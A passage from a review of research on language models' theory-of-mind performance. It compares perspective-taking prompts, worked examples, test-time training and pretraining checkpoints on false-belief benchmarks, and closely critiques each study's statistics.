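Wilf and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to test which parts of SimToM matter. When they put both steps into one prompt, the false-belief score fell from 81.0% to 58.75% on ToMi and from 70.5% to 50.75% on BigToM. The model tended to revert to describing the world as it was. They took this as evidence that the steps need separate prompts. However, the score on BigToM's true-belief questions, which require no filtering, also fell, from 92.75% to 58.75%. The model may simply have had trouble following the long combined instruction.

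Using two prompts is not sufficient either. When the first prompt was for step-by-step reasoning instead of the character's perspective, GPT-3.5 scored 31.75% on ToMi's false-belief questions and 37.25% on BigToM's.

The strongest evidence that filtering matters comes from a test in which four paid annotators did it by hand. They received the story and the character's name, but not the question, and deleted the sentences describing what the character didn't know. Given these filtered stories, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on the false-belief questions of both benchmarks, so most of its mistakes had come from deciding what to delete. Across all ToMi questions, it scored only 82%. Giving the model three solved examples of filtering from the same benchmark raised its false-belief scores less, to 85.5% on ToMi and 90.5% on BigToM.

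Deleting sentences works when the story states everything explicitly. Wilf and colleagues also tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a reading test based on real blog posts, where the model often has to infer what someone thinks from hints. In one case GPT-3.5 correctly guessed that a person who hadn't returned a message was busy with schoolwork. In others it made up premises. Wilf and colleagues described these results but did not score them.

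### Sixteen scenarios and 320 answers

Earlier in 2023, Moghaddam and Honey's *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* had reported even better results without any filtering. They tested GPT-4 and three older OpenAI models on short scenarios adapted from brain-imaging research. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping, and her sister moves them under the bed. The best prompt combined two worked examples with the instruction to think step by step. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 79% to 100%, GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 41 points to 91%, and Davinci-3's by 20 points to 83%. The oldest model, Davinci-2, did not benefit. People scored 87%, though they had 18 seconds to read each scenario and then answered from memory.

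Moghaddam and Honey report p-values below 0.001 for these gains, but they tested only 16 scenarios. They ran each one 20 times at a temperature of 0.4, for 320 answers, and treated every repetition as a separate participant. Their error bars therefore don't reflect how much the results would vary with other scenarios. GPT-4's gain of 21 points corresponds to about three of the 16 scenarios. If the prompt corrected exactly three and made none worse, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, with about seven corrected and none made worse, it would be 0.016.

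That larger gain depends partly on how Moghaddam and Honey marked the answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo did badly with the plain prompt mainly because it kept replying that the scenario didn't contain enough information. They marked every reply by hand, and counted a hedged one as correct if it included the right reasoning as one possibility. For example, they accepted a reply that the answer depended on whether the sister had told Sarah, but not one that said only that the answer was unclear. The worked examples showed the model how to reason about a character who has missed something, and also that a definite answer was expected.

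### Fixing the first words of the answer

SimToM was made for stories in which something changes without a character's knowledge. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Shoes-of-Others, a method meant to work for feelings, desires and intentions in ordinary conversations as well. It uses prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Those words are always "Let's put ourselves in X's shoes", where X is the character the question is about.

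They tested it on ToMATO, a set of about 5,400 questions about conversations, and on the English part of ToMBench, about 2,400 questions about short narratives. Each question has four options, so chance is 25%. OpenAI's interface does not allow prefilling, so they tested only three open models. The scores below are for first-order questions, averaged over five kinds of mental state and three runs.

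| Model | ToMATO: plain, step-by-step prefill, Shoes-of-Others | ToMBench: plain, step-by-step prefill, Shoes-of-Others |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.5%, 65.1%, 67.6% | 49.3%, 48.1%, 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9%, 64.0%, 67.5% | 49.2%, 54.6%, 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.4%, 80.0%, 83.1% | 66.0%, 61.3%, 68.0% |

The gain over the plain prompt is 10 to 13 points for Llama 3 8B and 2 to 3 points for the other two models. Shinoda and colleagues do not report significance tests with these scores. If the ToMBench averages come from 2,400 independent questions, the unpaired z-scores are about 1.9 for Mistral and 1.5 for Llama 3 70B. Both gains might be significant in a paired test.

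Llama 3 8B's large gain probably has more than one cause. When Shinoda and colleagues replaced the character's name in the prefilled sentence with "others", accuracy on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4%. With the wording "in shoes of others" it was 16.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options, so many of the model's replies must have contained no usable answer, or it must have favoured wrong options. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt also lowered its accuracy, to 25.6%. The right opening words may help Llama 3 8B partly by keeping its answers in a form that the scoring program can read.

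The same sentence did little as an instruction in the prompt. Llama 3 70B scored only 0.4 points lower than with prefilling on either benchmark, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored slightly lower on ToMATO than they did without the sentence, and GPT-4o mini lost 4 points on ToMBench. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that prefilling works by making the model's reasoning match its answer more closely. Their evidence is a correlation based on GPT-4o mini's judgments of which reasoning was more faithful.

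### Stating what a character does not know

Jeon and Lee argue that deleting events is the weak point of SimToM. They examined 50 false-belief questions from ToMi and found that in 18% of cases GPT-3.5 kept events the character had missed, and in 30% it removed events the character knew about. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and then Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The model reduced the story to Liam entering and leaving, with no mention of the radish, and then answered "bottle".

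Their method, PICTURE, keeps every event in the story. The first prompt has the model identify which events the character does and does not know about, then reason step by step towards the answer. The model writes sentences such as "Liam does not know about this event" next to Owen's move. A second prompt extracts the final answer from this text. On the same 50 questions, the two kinds of error fell to 2% and 6%.

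Jeon and Lee compared PICTURE with five other prompts on the 800 BigToM questions and 1,000 ToMi questions that Wilf and colleagues used, and on 1,540 belief questions from FANToM. The main experiment used the two Llama 2 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. PICTURE had the highest false-belief score in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, on average 7.3 points above the best alternative. It also came first with three more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

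The paper reports that all the improvements in the main experiment are significant at the 5% level in a t-test. The scores are averages over four runs with different random seeds, and their standard deviations are mostly below 1 point, so even small differences look reliable. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 90.5% with PICTURE and 89.1% with a prompt that asks for a plan first. That gap is about six standard errors based on the variation between runs, but less than one based on the variation across the 400 questions. GPT-4o's gain of 11.9 points on FANToM's false-belief questions is much larger than the error from the choice of questions, even after a generous allowance for questions that share a conversation.

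PICTURE also involves a trade-off on FANToM, where GPT-4o scored 79.6% on true-belief questions with it, compared with 89.0% with the plain prompt and 92.7% with the best alternative. Over all questions, PICTURE's lead shrinks to 3.2 points. GPT-4o showed no such trade-off on ToMi, where its true-belief score rose from 72.2% with SimToM to 91.1% with PICTURE.

Wilf and colleagues did not design SimToM for FANToM, and its results there are uneven. With GPT-3.5, SimToM scored 27.0% on false beliefs, 22 points below chain of thought. It also scored lower than chain of thought with both Llama 2 models. It scored higher with GPT-4o and the three recent models, by 31 points with Gemma 3 and by 1 to 4 points with the other three. Filtering seems to have caused some of GPT-3.5's low score. When Jeon and Lee added a filtering step after PICTURE's reasoning, PICTURE's false-belief score on FANToM fell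 from 58.1% to 34.6%.

PICTURE's advantage varies with the kind of question. On OpenToM, GPT-3.5 scored 22 points higher with PICTURE than with the next best prompt on the simplest first-order questions about where an object is, but only 3 points higher on questions about attitudes. OpenToM uses F1 scores, which combine missed and mistaken answers, so these are not quite percentages correct. On ToMBench questions about intentions, desires and non-literal remarks, the lead was about 2 points. On Hi-ToM, it was 5.5 points for third-order beliefs and 2.1 for fourth-order ones. Jeon and Lee expected this variation because reminding the model what a character has missed helps less when the character has missed nothing.

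They also varied the wording of their prompt, which few studies of prompts do. With six versions of the question about what the character knows, GPT-3.5 scored between 74.1% and 77.5% on all ToMi questions, compared with 72.6% with SimToM. The main experiment used the best of the six wordings, which beat SimToM by 4.9 points, while the average lead across all six was 2.9 points.

Two other versions were meant to mislead the model. When told to completely ignore what the character thinks, GPT-3.5 still answered 76.7% of the false-belief questions correctly, 12 points more than with the plain prompt. When a remark about the weather replaced that instruction, it answered 57.8% correctly. Much of the effect apparently comes from drawing attention to the character's thoughts in any way, together with the rules about rooms that PICTURE shares with SimToM.

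### Step-by-step prompts on altered stories

All these prompts work best on stories in which a character misses a change. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested stories that depart from this pattern. They wrote seven scenarios by hand and altered them in up to ten ways, for example by making the container transparent, giving the character a label she can't read, or having a known trickster supply the information. Six open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B and DBRX, answered with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. This prompt is close to perspective-taking because it required the model to record the character's belief after every sentence.

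On the unaltered stories, this raised the average false-belief score from 67.2% to 89.6%. Across all false-belief questions, altered and unaltered, the average rose only from 49.9% to 53.8%. The effect depended on the alteration. Scores rose by 25 points for the trickster stories and by 12 when the alteration only added irrelevant details. They fell by 12 points both when an object changed by itself, such as a ripening mango, and when the character had to infer the contents of a gift from what her parents knew about her tastes.

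Nickel and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts should be used selectively, but they have too little data to show for which stories. The full set has 1,088 questions, but most are controls, and each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions per alteration. DBRX's fall from 28.6% to 7.1% on the gift stories is a drop from four correct answers to one, and the paper's 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely. Pooling the six models doesn't make the losses significant. Even if every answer counted as independent, the two falls of 12 points would have z-scores of about −1.3 and −1.7, and the overall gain of 3.9 points would have one of about 1.6. The gains on the unaltered and trickster stories would be significant on that assumption, but it is unrealistic because all six models answered the same few questions.

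Across all 1,088 questions, including controls, the six models averaged 78.5% without the prompt and 79.1% with it. Newer models trained to reason with reinforcement learning may handle altered stories better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes these models' remaining errors to trouble finding the right line of reasoning rather than a missing ability. In one error, the model's output described the problem as a classic false-belief task, although the alteration had made it a different kind of problem.

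### When asking about a perspective makes things worse

A much larger experiment on current models found that asking a model about someone's perspective can hurt its performance. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, adapted a task that psychologists use with adults. The model receives a picture of numbered blocks on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides the largest block from the director's view. The director says "move the largest block", and the model must answer with a block's number. The intended answer is the largest block that the director can see.

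One version of the prompt first asked the model to list the blocks the director can see. This is the first step of SimToM, except that nothing is removed from the prompt afterwards. The models mostly listed the right blocks, yet the added question raised the share of replies choosing the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points in six GPT models, from GPT-5.5 to smaller versions of GPT-6. Without the question, five of the six chose that block in at most 7% of replies. The share also rose by 17 points for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, but did not detectably change for two other models.

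The design makes it unlikely that the results are due to chance. Each prompt covered 160 scenes with five replies per scene. Guo and colleagues clustered the replies by scene, corrected for multiple comparisons, and compared prompts that differed in only one part. Asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of which ones the director could see, changed the GPT models' choices of the hidden block by at most 5.4 points, so the effect comes from the content of the question.

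Guo and colleagues think the preliminary question changes how the model interprets the request. They suggest that after answering a question about the director's view, the model interprets the next question, about its own move, as one about its own view. Qwen's written reasoning supports this. In 318 of the 334 cases where Qwen chose the hidden block, its reasoning treated that block as one the director could not see. When the researchers asked three of the GPT models which block the director *meant*, the preliminary question raised the rate of hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points.

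The effect persisted in these three models even when the preliminary question came in a separate turn of the conversation, with a rise of between 28 and 95 points. Separate prompts may therefore help SimToM mainly because the second one leaves out what the character missed. The effect can also go the other way. Guo and colleagues cite a similar experiment with nine models in which asking what the director sees raised correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. They could not determine which difference between the two designs explained the opposite results.

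In their own experiment, it helped to add a sentence saying that the director does not know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones. PICTURE similarly has the model state what a character does not know. With the added sentence, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct list but chose the hidden block. The six GPT models still chose the intended block in only 53% to 96% of replies, because they often picked the visible block with the largest number on it.

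## Reminders, worked examples and small weight updates compared on the same models

Most of the experiments so far compared one prompt with another. Saxena and colleagues compared prompts, worked examples and brief training on the same models and questions. They tested twelve configurations, adapted to each benchmark, on three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The questions came from SimpleToM, Hi-ToM, OpenToM and DynToM, a 2025 benchmark in which characters' beliefs, feelings and intentions change over five scenes.

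### Recognising a mental state and applying it

In one SimpleToM story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, which tests whether the model can recognise her mental state. The other two test whether it can apply that mental state to predict whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and to judge whether paying was reasonable.

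Llama answered 99.4% of the recognition questions correctly, 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgment questions. It usually picked what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, so it wasn't guessing, even though its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing.

Larger models have the same weakness. In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. GPT-5 scored 98.5% on recognition, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgment, and their paired bootstrap puts its gap between recognition and behaviour at 31 to 37 points. o1-preview had the best behaviour score, 84.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best judgment score, 65.8%. *DialToM* (2026) mentions a similar gap on another benchmark, RecToM. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that accept images and found that telling a model to reason at a particular order of belief did not reliably change how it acted in a coordination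 task.

However, the recognition scores may overstate the models' ability. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100%, which is what GPT-oss scored. Not all models tend to answer "no" (GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5%), but Llama's 99.4% is weak evidence that it worked out what Mary could see.

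### The interventions

Gu and colleagues introduced the mental-state reminder, in which the model first answers the awareness question. The researchers then paste that question and the model's own answer, right or wrong, above the question about behaviour or judgment.

Two other prompts have the model write notes before it answers. One is a version of SimToM, but its second prompt still contains the full story, including what the character missed, so this is a weaker test of the method. The other is a symbolic belief tracker, in which the model lists who believes what, when, and on what evidence. This tracker is a simpler version of an earlier system that built a graph of beliefs sentence by sentence.

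Worked examples are questions with their correct answers, placed in the prompt. SimpleToM prompts include one, a behaviour question from the same family of scenarios. Prompts for the other benchmarks include up to four, about the same story or sequence of scenes as the test question.

Test-time training uses the same answered questions to change the weights. Saxena and colleagues attached a small LoRA add-on to the top quarter of the model's layers. For each answered question, the model gives every option $c$ a log-probability $s_c$, and the loss is

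$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{correct}}}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives the correct option divided by the total probability it gives all the listed options. Three gradient steps, small adjustments that lower the loss, raise this fraction. The adapted model then answers the new question, and the add-on returns to its starting state before the next question. An episode takes about 0.4 seconds with the two smaller models.

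In every condition, the model's answer is the option whose words it assigns the highest probability. The chain-of-thought condition therefore only adds an instruction to think step by step, and the model writes no reasoning before the options are scored. The weak results in this condition are little evidence of how well actual step-by-step reasoning would work.

### Behaviour improved more than judgment

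The table gives SimpleToM scores for behaviour and then judgment. Guessing would score 50% on both.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 28.9%, 26.2% | 50.7%, 74.0% | 69.6%, 3.1% |
| Test-time training | 37.1%, 26.4% | 55.0%, 74.5% | 71.4%, 5.3% |
| One worked example | 66.0%, 14.0% | 60.5%, 45.4% | 73.4%, 26.8% |
| Reminder | 63.2%, 34.0% | 62.0%, 85.4% | 74.8%, 17.6% |
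| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7%, 33.7% | 66.4%, 86.4% | 77.3%, 18.7% |

Llama's behaviour score rose by 34.3 points with the reminder alone, 8.2 with test-time training alone, and 40.8 with both. Test-time training therefore added 6.5 points on top of the reminder.

Saxena and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval for each score, based on 1,147 questions of each kind, but not for the differences between scores. The intervals for Llama's behaviour score don't overlap: 26.3% to 31.6% unaided, 34.4% to 39.9% with test-time training, 60.4% to 66.0% with the reminder and 67.3% to 72.3% with both. If we treat the scores as independent, the 6.5 points Llama gains from adding training to the reminder have a z-score of about 3.4. Qwen gains 4.4 points (z = 2.3) and GPT-oss 2.5 (z = 1.4), so only Llama's gain is clear. Llama scores 66.0% with the worked example and 63.2% with the reminder,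 but these differ by only 1.4 standard errors, so the two methods can't be ranked for Llama.

These intervals are too narrow because they treat every story as independent. Gu and colleagues had language models write several stories around each set of characters and objects, and the 1,147 stories share 319 objects, or about 3.6 stories per object. If results for stories that share an object had a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors would grow by about half and Llama's z-score would fall from 3.4 to 2.2. The reminder's gain of 34 points would still be clearly significant.

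The worked example more than doubled Llama's behaviour score but cut its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Qwen's judgment score fell from 74.0% to 45.4%. Both drops are far outside the intervals. GPT-oss's judgment score rose from 3.1% to 26.8%, which is still well below guessing. The example is always a question about behaviour, so it shows the model how to choose an action but not how to judge one.

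An average can also hide which questions improved. Adding test-time training to the reminder raised Qwen's overall SimpleToM score by 5.5 points, the largest such increase of the three models. Two thirds of that increase came from recognition questions, where the score rose from 83.6% to 94.7%. This is unexpected because the reminder appears only with questions about behaviour and judgment, and the recognition score was 83.0% with test-time training alone.

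### How much of the answer the reminder supplies

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the gap arises either because the models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or because they have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. The researchers take the gains as support for the second explanation, but concede that a gain doesn't prove the models had the knowledge beforehand.

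The reminder draws attention to what Mary is aware of and also states that she is unaware of the mould. Llama then only has to infer that she will pay for the chips. The rise to 63.2% shows that Llama can often make this inference, but not that it would have worked out by itself that she didn't know about the mould.

In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues separated the two effects in larger models. They tried a step-by-step prompt that also told the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of, without saying what Mary knows. The scores are again given for behaviour first, then judgment.

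| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.5%, 15.3% | 58.2%, 10.0% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| Step by step | 62.8%, 39.2% | 57.2%, 35.2% | 77.2%, 39.4% |
| Step by step with the hint | 87.4%, 86.7% | 87.5%, 79.9% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
| Reminder | 82.8%, 42.2% | 89.5%, 25.8% | 96.9%, 84.1% |

The hint worked about as well as the reminder for predicting behaviour. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake inside. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without the hint, it predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. With the hint, it noted that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help. So these larger models could find the missing fact once the hint pointed them towards it. Saxena and colleagues did not make this comparison on their smaller models.

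Neither study can show whether the help made the models better at telling who knows what. Nobody in SimpleToM knows the hidden fact, so a model that always assumed ignorance would improve on all three kinds of question. Several perspective-taking prompts raised false-belief scores but lowered true-belief scores, and the same could be happening here undetected. Checking for this would require matching stories in which the character knows the fact, for example because Mary has opened the can and looked inside.

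The two papers also report different scores for Llama-3.1-8B without any help. Gu and colleagues had the model reply with a letter and measured 88.1% on recognition, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options and measured 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. The reminder raised behaviour scores in both studies, by 21 and 34 points, but it cut judgment from 54.6% to 27.2% in the first and raised it from 26.2% to 34.0% in the second. These differences may come from how the questions were posed and scored, which a bootstrap over questions would not detect. The gain on behaviour is therefore much better supported than any claim about the reminder's effect on Llama's judgment.

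### Worked examples from the same story

On the other three benchmarks, the best method depended on the model. The table shows overall accuracy. "Best prompt" excludes worked examples, and "best with training" is the highest score from any version of test-time training, with or without a prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Unaided | Best prompt | Best with training | Examples, same story | Examples, other stories |
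|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, Llama | 41.4% | 47.5% | 55.3% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen | 40.7% | 43.8% | 53.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% |
| Hi-ToM, GPT-oss | 32.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 39.5% | 29.3% |
| OpenToM, Llama | 42.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 56.4% | 48.5% |
| OpenToM, Qwen | 40.5% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 60.4% | 42.3% |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss | 35.6% | 35.8% | 36.3% | 28.9% | 27.8% |
| DynToM, Llama | 19.7% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
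| DynToM, Qwen | 35.7% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| DynToM, GPT-oss | 13.0% | 14.4% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 13.6% |

Worked examples from the same story gave Llama and Qwen their highest scores on all three benchmarks. On Hi-ToM, GPT-oss scored 47.3% with test-time training, 7.8 points higher than with worked examples. The reported interval of 46.3% to 48.3% is implausibly narrow for 1,200 questions, but the lead would still be about 3.9 standard errors with an interval of normal width. Worked examples lowered GPT-oss's score on OpenToM. The symbolic tracker raised Llama's score on Hi-ToM by 6.1 points but lowered GPT-oss's by 6.9.

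The last column suggests why the examples helped so much on Hi-ToM. Each Hi-ToM story has one question for each order, and the prompt could include up to four answered questions about the same story. An answer that gives Anne's belief about where the object is also narrows down where Bob thinks Anne thinks it is. When the examples came from other stories, Llama's gain fell from 18.9 points to 1.1, which is not distinguishable from zero. Qwen's gain fell from 19.9 points to 7.5 on Hi-ToM and from 19.9 to 1.8 on OpenToM. Most of these gains therefore came from information about the particular story, which a model would not have for a new story.

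DynToM is an exception. Llama kept 10.7 points of its 12.9-point gain when the examples came from other sequences of scenes, so it had probably learned something about the form of the questions. Scores still remained low. Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. Qwen reached 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%, about what guessing would give. Even with the correct mental states, these models usually failed to work out how those states had changed.

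Test-time training relies on the same answers. When Saxena and colleagues trained the add-on to predict the text of the stories, without the answers, Llama's Hi-ToM score stayed at 41.4%. Training on the answers raised it to 54.4%. They did not repeat test-time training with answers from other stories, so it is unknown how much of the 13-point gain would remain.

Test-time training has done better elsewhere. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary worked examples on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With ten examples per task, accuracy was 50.5% with worked examples alone and 57.8% with test-time training. But their method also kept the examples in the prompt, whereas Saxena and colleagues did not test examples and training together. It also trained the model to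 answer each example with the others in view. On a set of visual puzzles, training on each example separately, as Saxena and colleagues did, solved 38% fewer puzzles than the full method.

### Picking the best of many configurations

Choosing the best of several attempts exaggerates the gain, so the highest score in each row of a table like this one is probably a little too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that this effect, known as the winner's curse, inflated the top scores on 14 leaderboards by 0.09 to 3.86 points. They checked their correction by choosing the winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

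Scores are inflated in the same way when researchers choose between prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. Part of that difference is a real advantage of the best prompt. A fairer comparison is with the scores they got by choosing a prompt on half of the questions and testing it on the other half, which were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's reported score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes experiments in which a model rewrites its own instructions, and there too the inflation was about as large as the noise in the scores would predict.

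Saxena and colleagues chose their best configurations on the same questions they used to report the gains, which could inflate those gains. A Hi-ToM score near 41% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If ten methods had no effect and their errors were independent, the best of them would still appear roughly 2.2 points better than no help. The inflation is smaller when the methods share questions, because their errors are then correlated, but having several questions about one story increases it.

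An error of that size hardly affects the gains of 13 to 20 points for Llama and Qwen on Hi-ToM and OpenToM. It matters for GPT-oss, whose best configuration on OpenToM gained 0.7 points, less than the roughly 1.6 points expected from picking the best of ten useless methods. GPT-oss's gain of 1.4 points on DynToM is only about 1.6 standard errors, even before allowing for the choice among methods. The error also matters for ranking methods with similar scores. On Hi-ToM, Llama scored 55.3% with the symbolic tracker and test-time training and 54.4% with test-time training alone, and a new set of questions could easily reverse the order.

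## Pretraining, instruction tuning and other training not aimed at theory of mind

Every method described so far started from a trained model that could already answer some of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored far above chance on Hi-ToM without any of these methods. That score came from pretraining and instruction tuning.

To see which part of this training matters, researchers need to compare the same model at different stages of training. They can do this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights that developers save partway through training. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, but the developers of the open model families Pythia and Olmo2 have published a series of them for each model.

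### Following a model through pretraining

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses these checkpoints to trace the false-belief accuracy of four Pythia and three Olmo2 models. The test passages resemble the Sally-Anne story. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The model is correct if it gives the right place a higher probability than the wrong one, so chance is 50%. There are 12 stories with 16 versions each, making 192 passages. The versions vary what the character saw, how the last sentence begins, and the order in which the story mentions the two places. Because the model only has to continue a sentence, the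 same test works for an early checkpoint and a finished assistant.

The Pythia models stayed around chance throughout pretraining, even the largest, with 12 billion parameters. The smallest Olmo2 model, with 1 billion parameters, also stayed around chance, although it was trained on about 13 times as much text. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, both late in pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that improvement requires both a large model and a large amount of text.

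Their regression predicts whether each answer is right from the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the type of passage. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. Near 50%, a change of 0.1 in log-odds changes the probability by about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate for the interaction between size and amount of text is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.008. If a model is one standard deviation larger, an extra standard deviation of text therefore raises its log-odds by a further 0.07, or a little under 2 percentage points.

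The estimate is almost nine standard errors from zero, but this is weaker evidence than it suggests because the analysis treats each answer as a separate observation, pooled over all the checkpoints. The answers are far from independent, since each model was tested on the same 192 passages at every checkpoint and neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar answers. The sample also has only seven models, from two families that differ in their data and design as well as in the amount of training text. The test therefore shows a stable pattern in these seven models but can't show that more training text would help a different one.

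For a claim about models in general, each model should count as one observation. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 41 finished models from five families, using the same 192 passages. A model with ten times as many weights scored about 8 points higher on average, with a standard error of 2. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect. The regression estimated separate effects for model size and amount of training text, so it did not test the combined effect that Rivière and colleagues found.

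The models averaged 56.4%, the best reached 74.5%, and people scored about 82.7%. Trott and colleagues also tested each model separately, with passages as the unit of analysis. After Holm's correction, only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move.

### The word "thinks"

The wording of the last sentence mattered a great deal. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) also followed Olmo2 through training, including a version with 32 billion weights. The table shows accuracy at the end of the main pretraining phase. Each score is based on 48 passages, and the last column averages the other four.

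| Olmo2 model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 51.6% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% | 64.1% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% | 72.9% |

With "thinks", the two largest models got almost every false-belief passage right and most true-belief passages wrong. They tended to name the object's old location whether or not the character had seen it move. These models would look nearly perfect on a test that used only false-belief passages with "thinks".

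"Thinks" is a non-factive verb. "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" leaves open whether it is there, while "David knows the wine is in the fridge" implies that it is. People often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, so a model trained on text could learn to associate the word with error. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, and its size was close to the middle of the range for models. However, the models were much less sensitive than people to what the character had seen.

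Rivière and colleagues found another sign that the 13-billion-parameter model was reacting to the word "thinks". They changed the last sentence to be about Marta, who moved the wine herself and must know where it is. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model favoured the old location. The wording multiplied the odds of that location by about nine ($2^{3.19}$, since this analysis uses base-2 logarithms). Those odds were also about 2.5 times higher when David had missed the move, although the sentence wasn't about him. The unit of analysis is a single passage read by one model, so the result is reliable for this model on passages like these.

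The same model usually did better on plain questions about the story than on questions about beliefs, and it learned to answer the plain questions earlier. It could say where the object was at the start and end, and who had moved it. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the person who moved it later. This is odd for a model that seems to track beliefs, because what each character knows depends on who did what.

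Kouwenhoven and colleagues also altered the internal activity of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. They measured the average difference in activity between passages with and without "thinks", then added that difference to the model's activity as it read passages with "goes to get". Accuracy rose on false-belief passages and fell on true-belief ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the model's representation of "thinks" drives its answers.

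Tuning Olmo2 into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of replies, and then reinforcement learning did not remove the bias. Rivière and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly on false-belief passages with "goes to get". Its accuracy on passages with "thinks" hardly changed, so the true-belief score stayed low. They report this for only one model, without a significance test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested a wider set of models and found that instruction tuning partly reduced the effect of the wording. In both studies the improvement came on false-belief passages without "thinks", so the results are compatible.

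If the bias comes from the training text, changing that text should change the bias. Hu and colleagues propose training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", because children who hear more of this language tend to develop theory of mind earlier. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for pretraining on text without Sally-Anne-type stories. They checked that their 192 passages do not appear in Olmo2's training data, which rules out memorised answers, but the data may still contain stories with the same plot. None of the studies in this section varied the pretraining text while holding everything else fixed. Comparing Pythia with Olmo2 does not isolate the effect of the text, because the two families differ in too many other ways.

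### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

The idea that models get theory of mind from instruction tuning goes back largely to a 2023 study by van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, reprinted in van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025). The study compared four base models, which had only been through pretraining, and seven instruction-tuned models with 37 children aged 7 to 8 and 36 aged 9 to 10. The younger children took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and a test of lies, jokes and sarcasm. The older children answered questions about stories with up to five levels of nested mental states.

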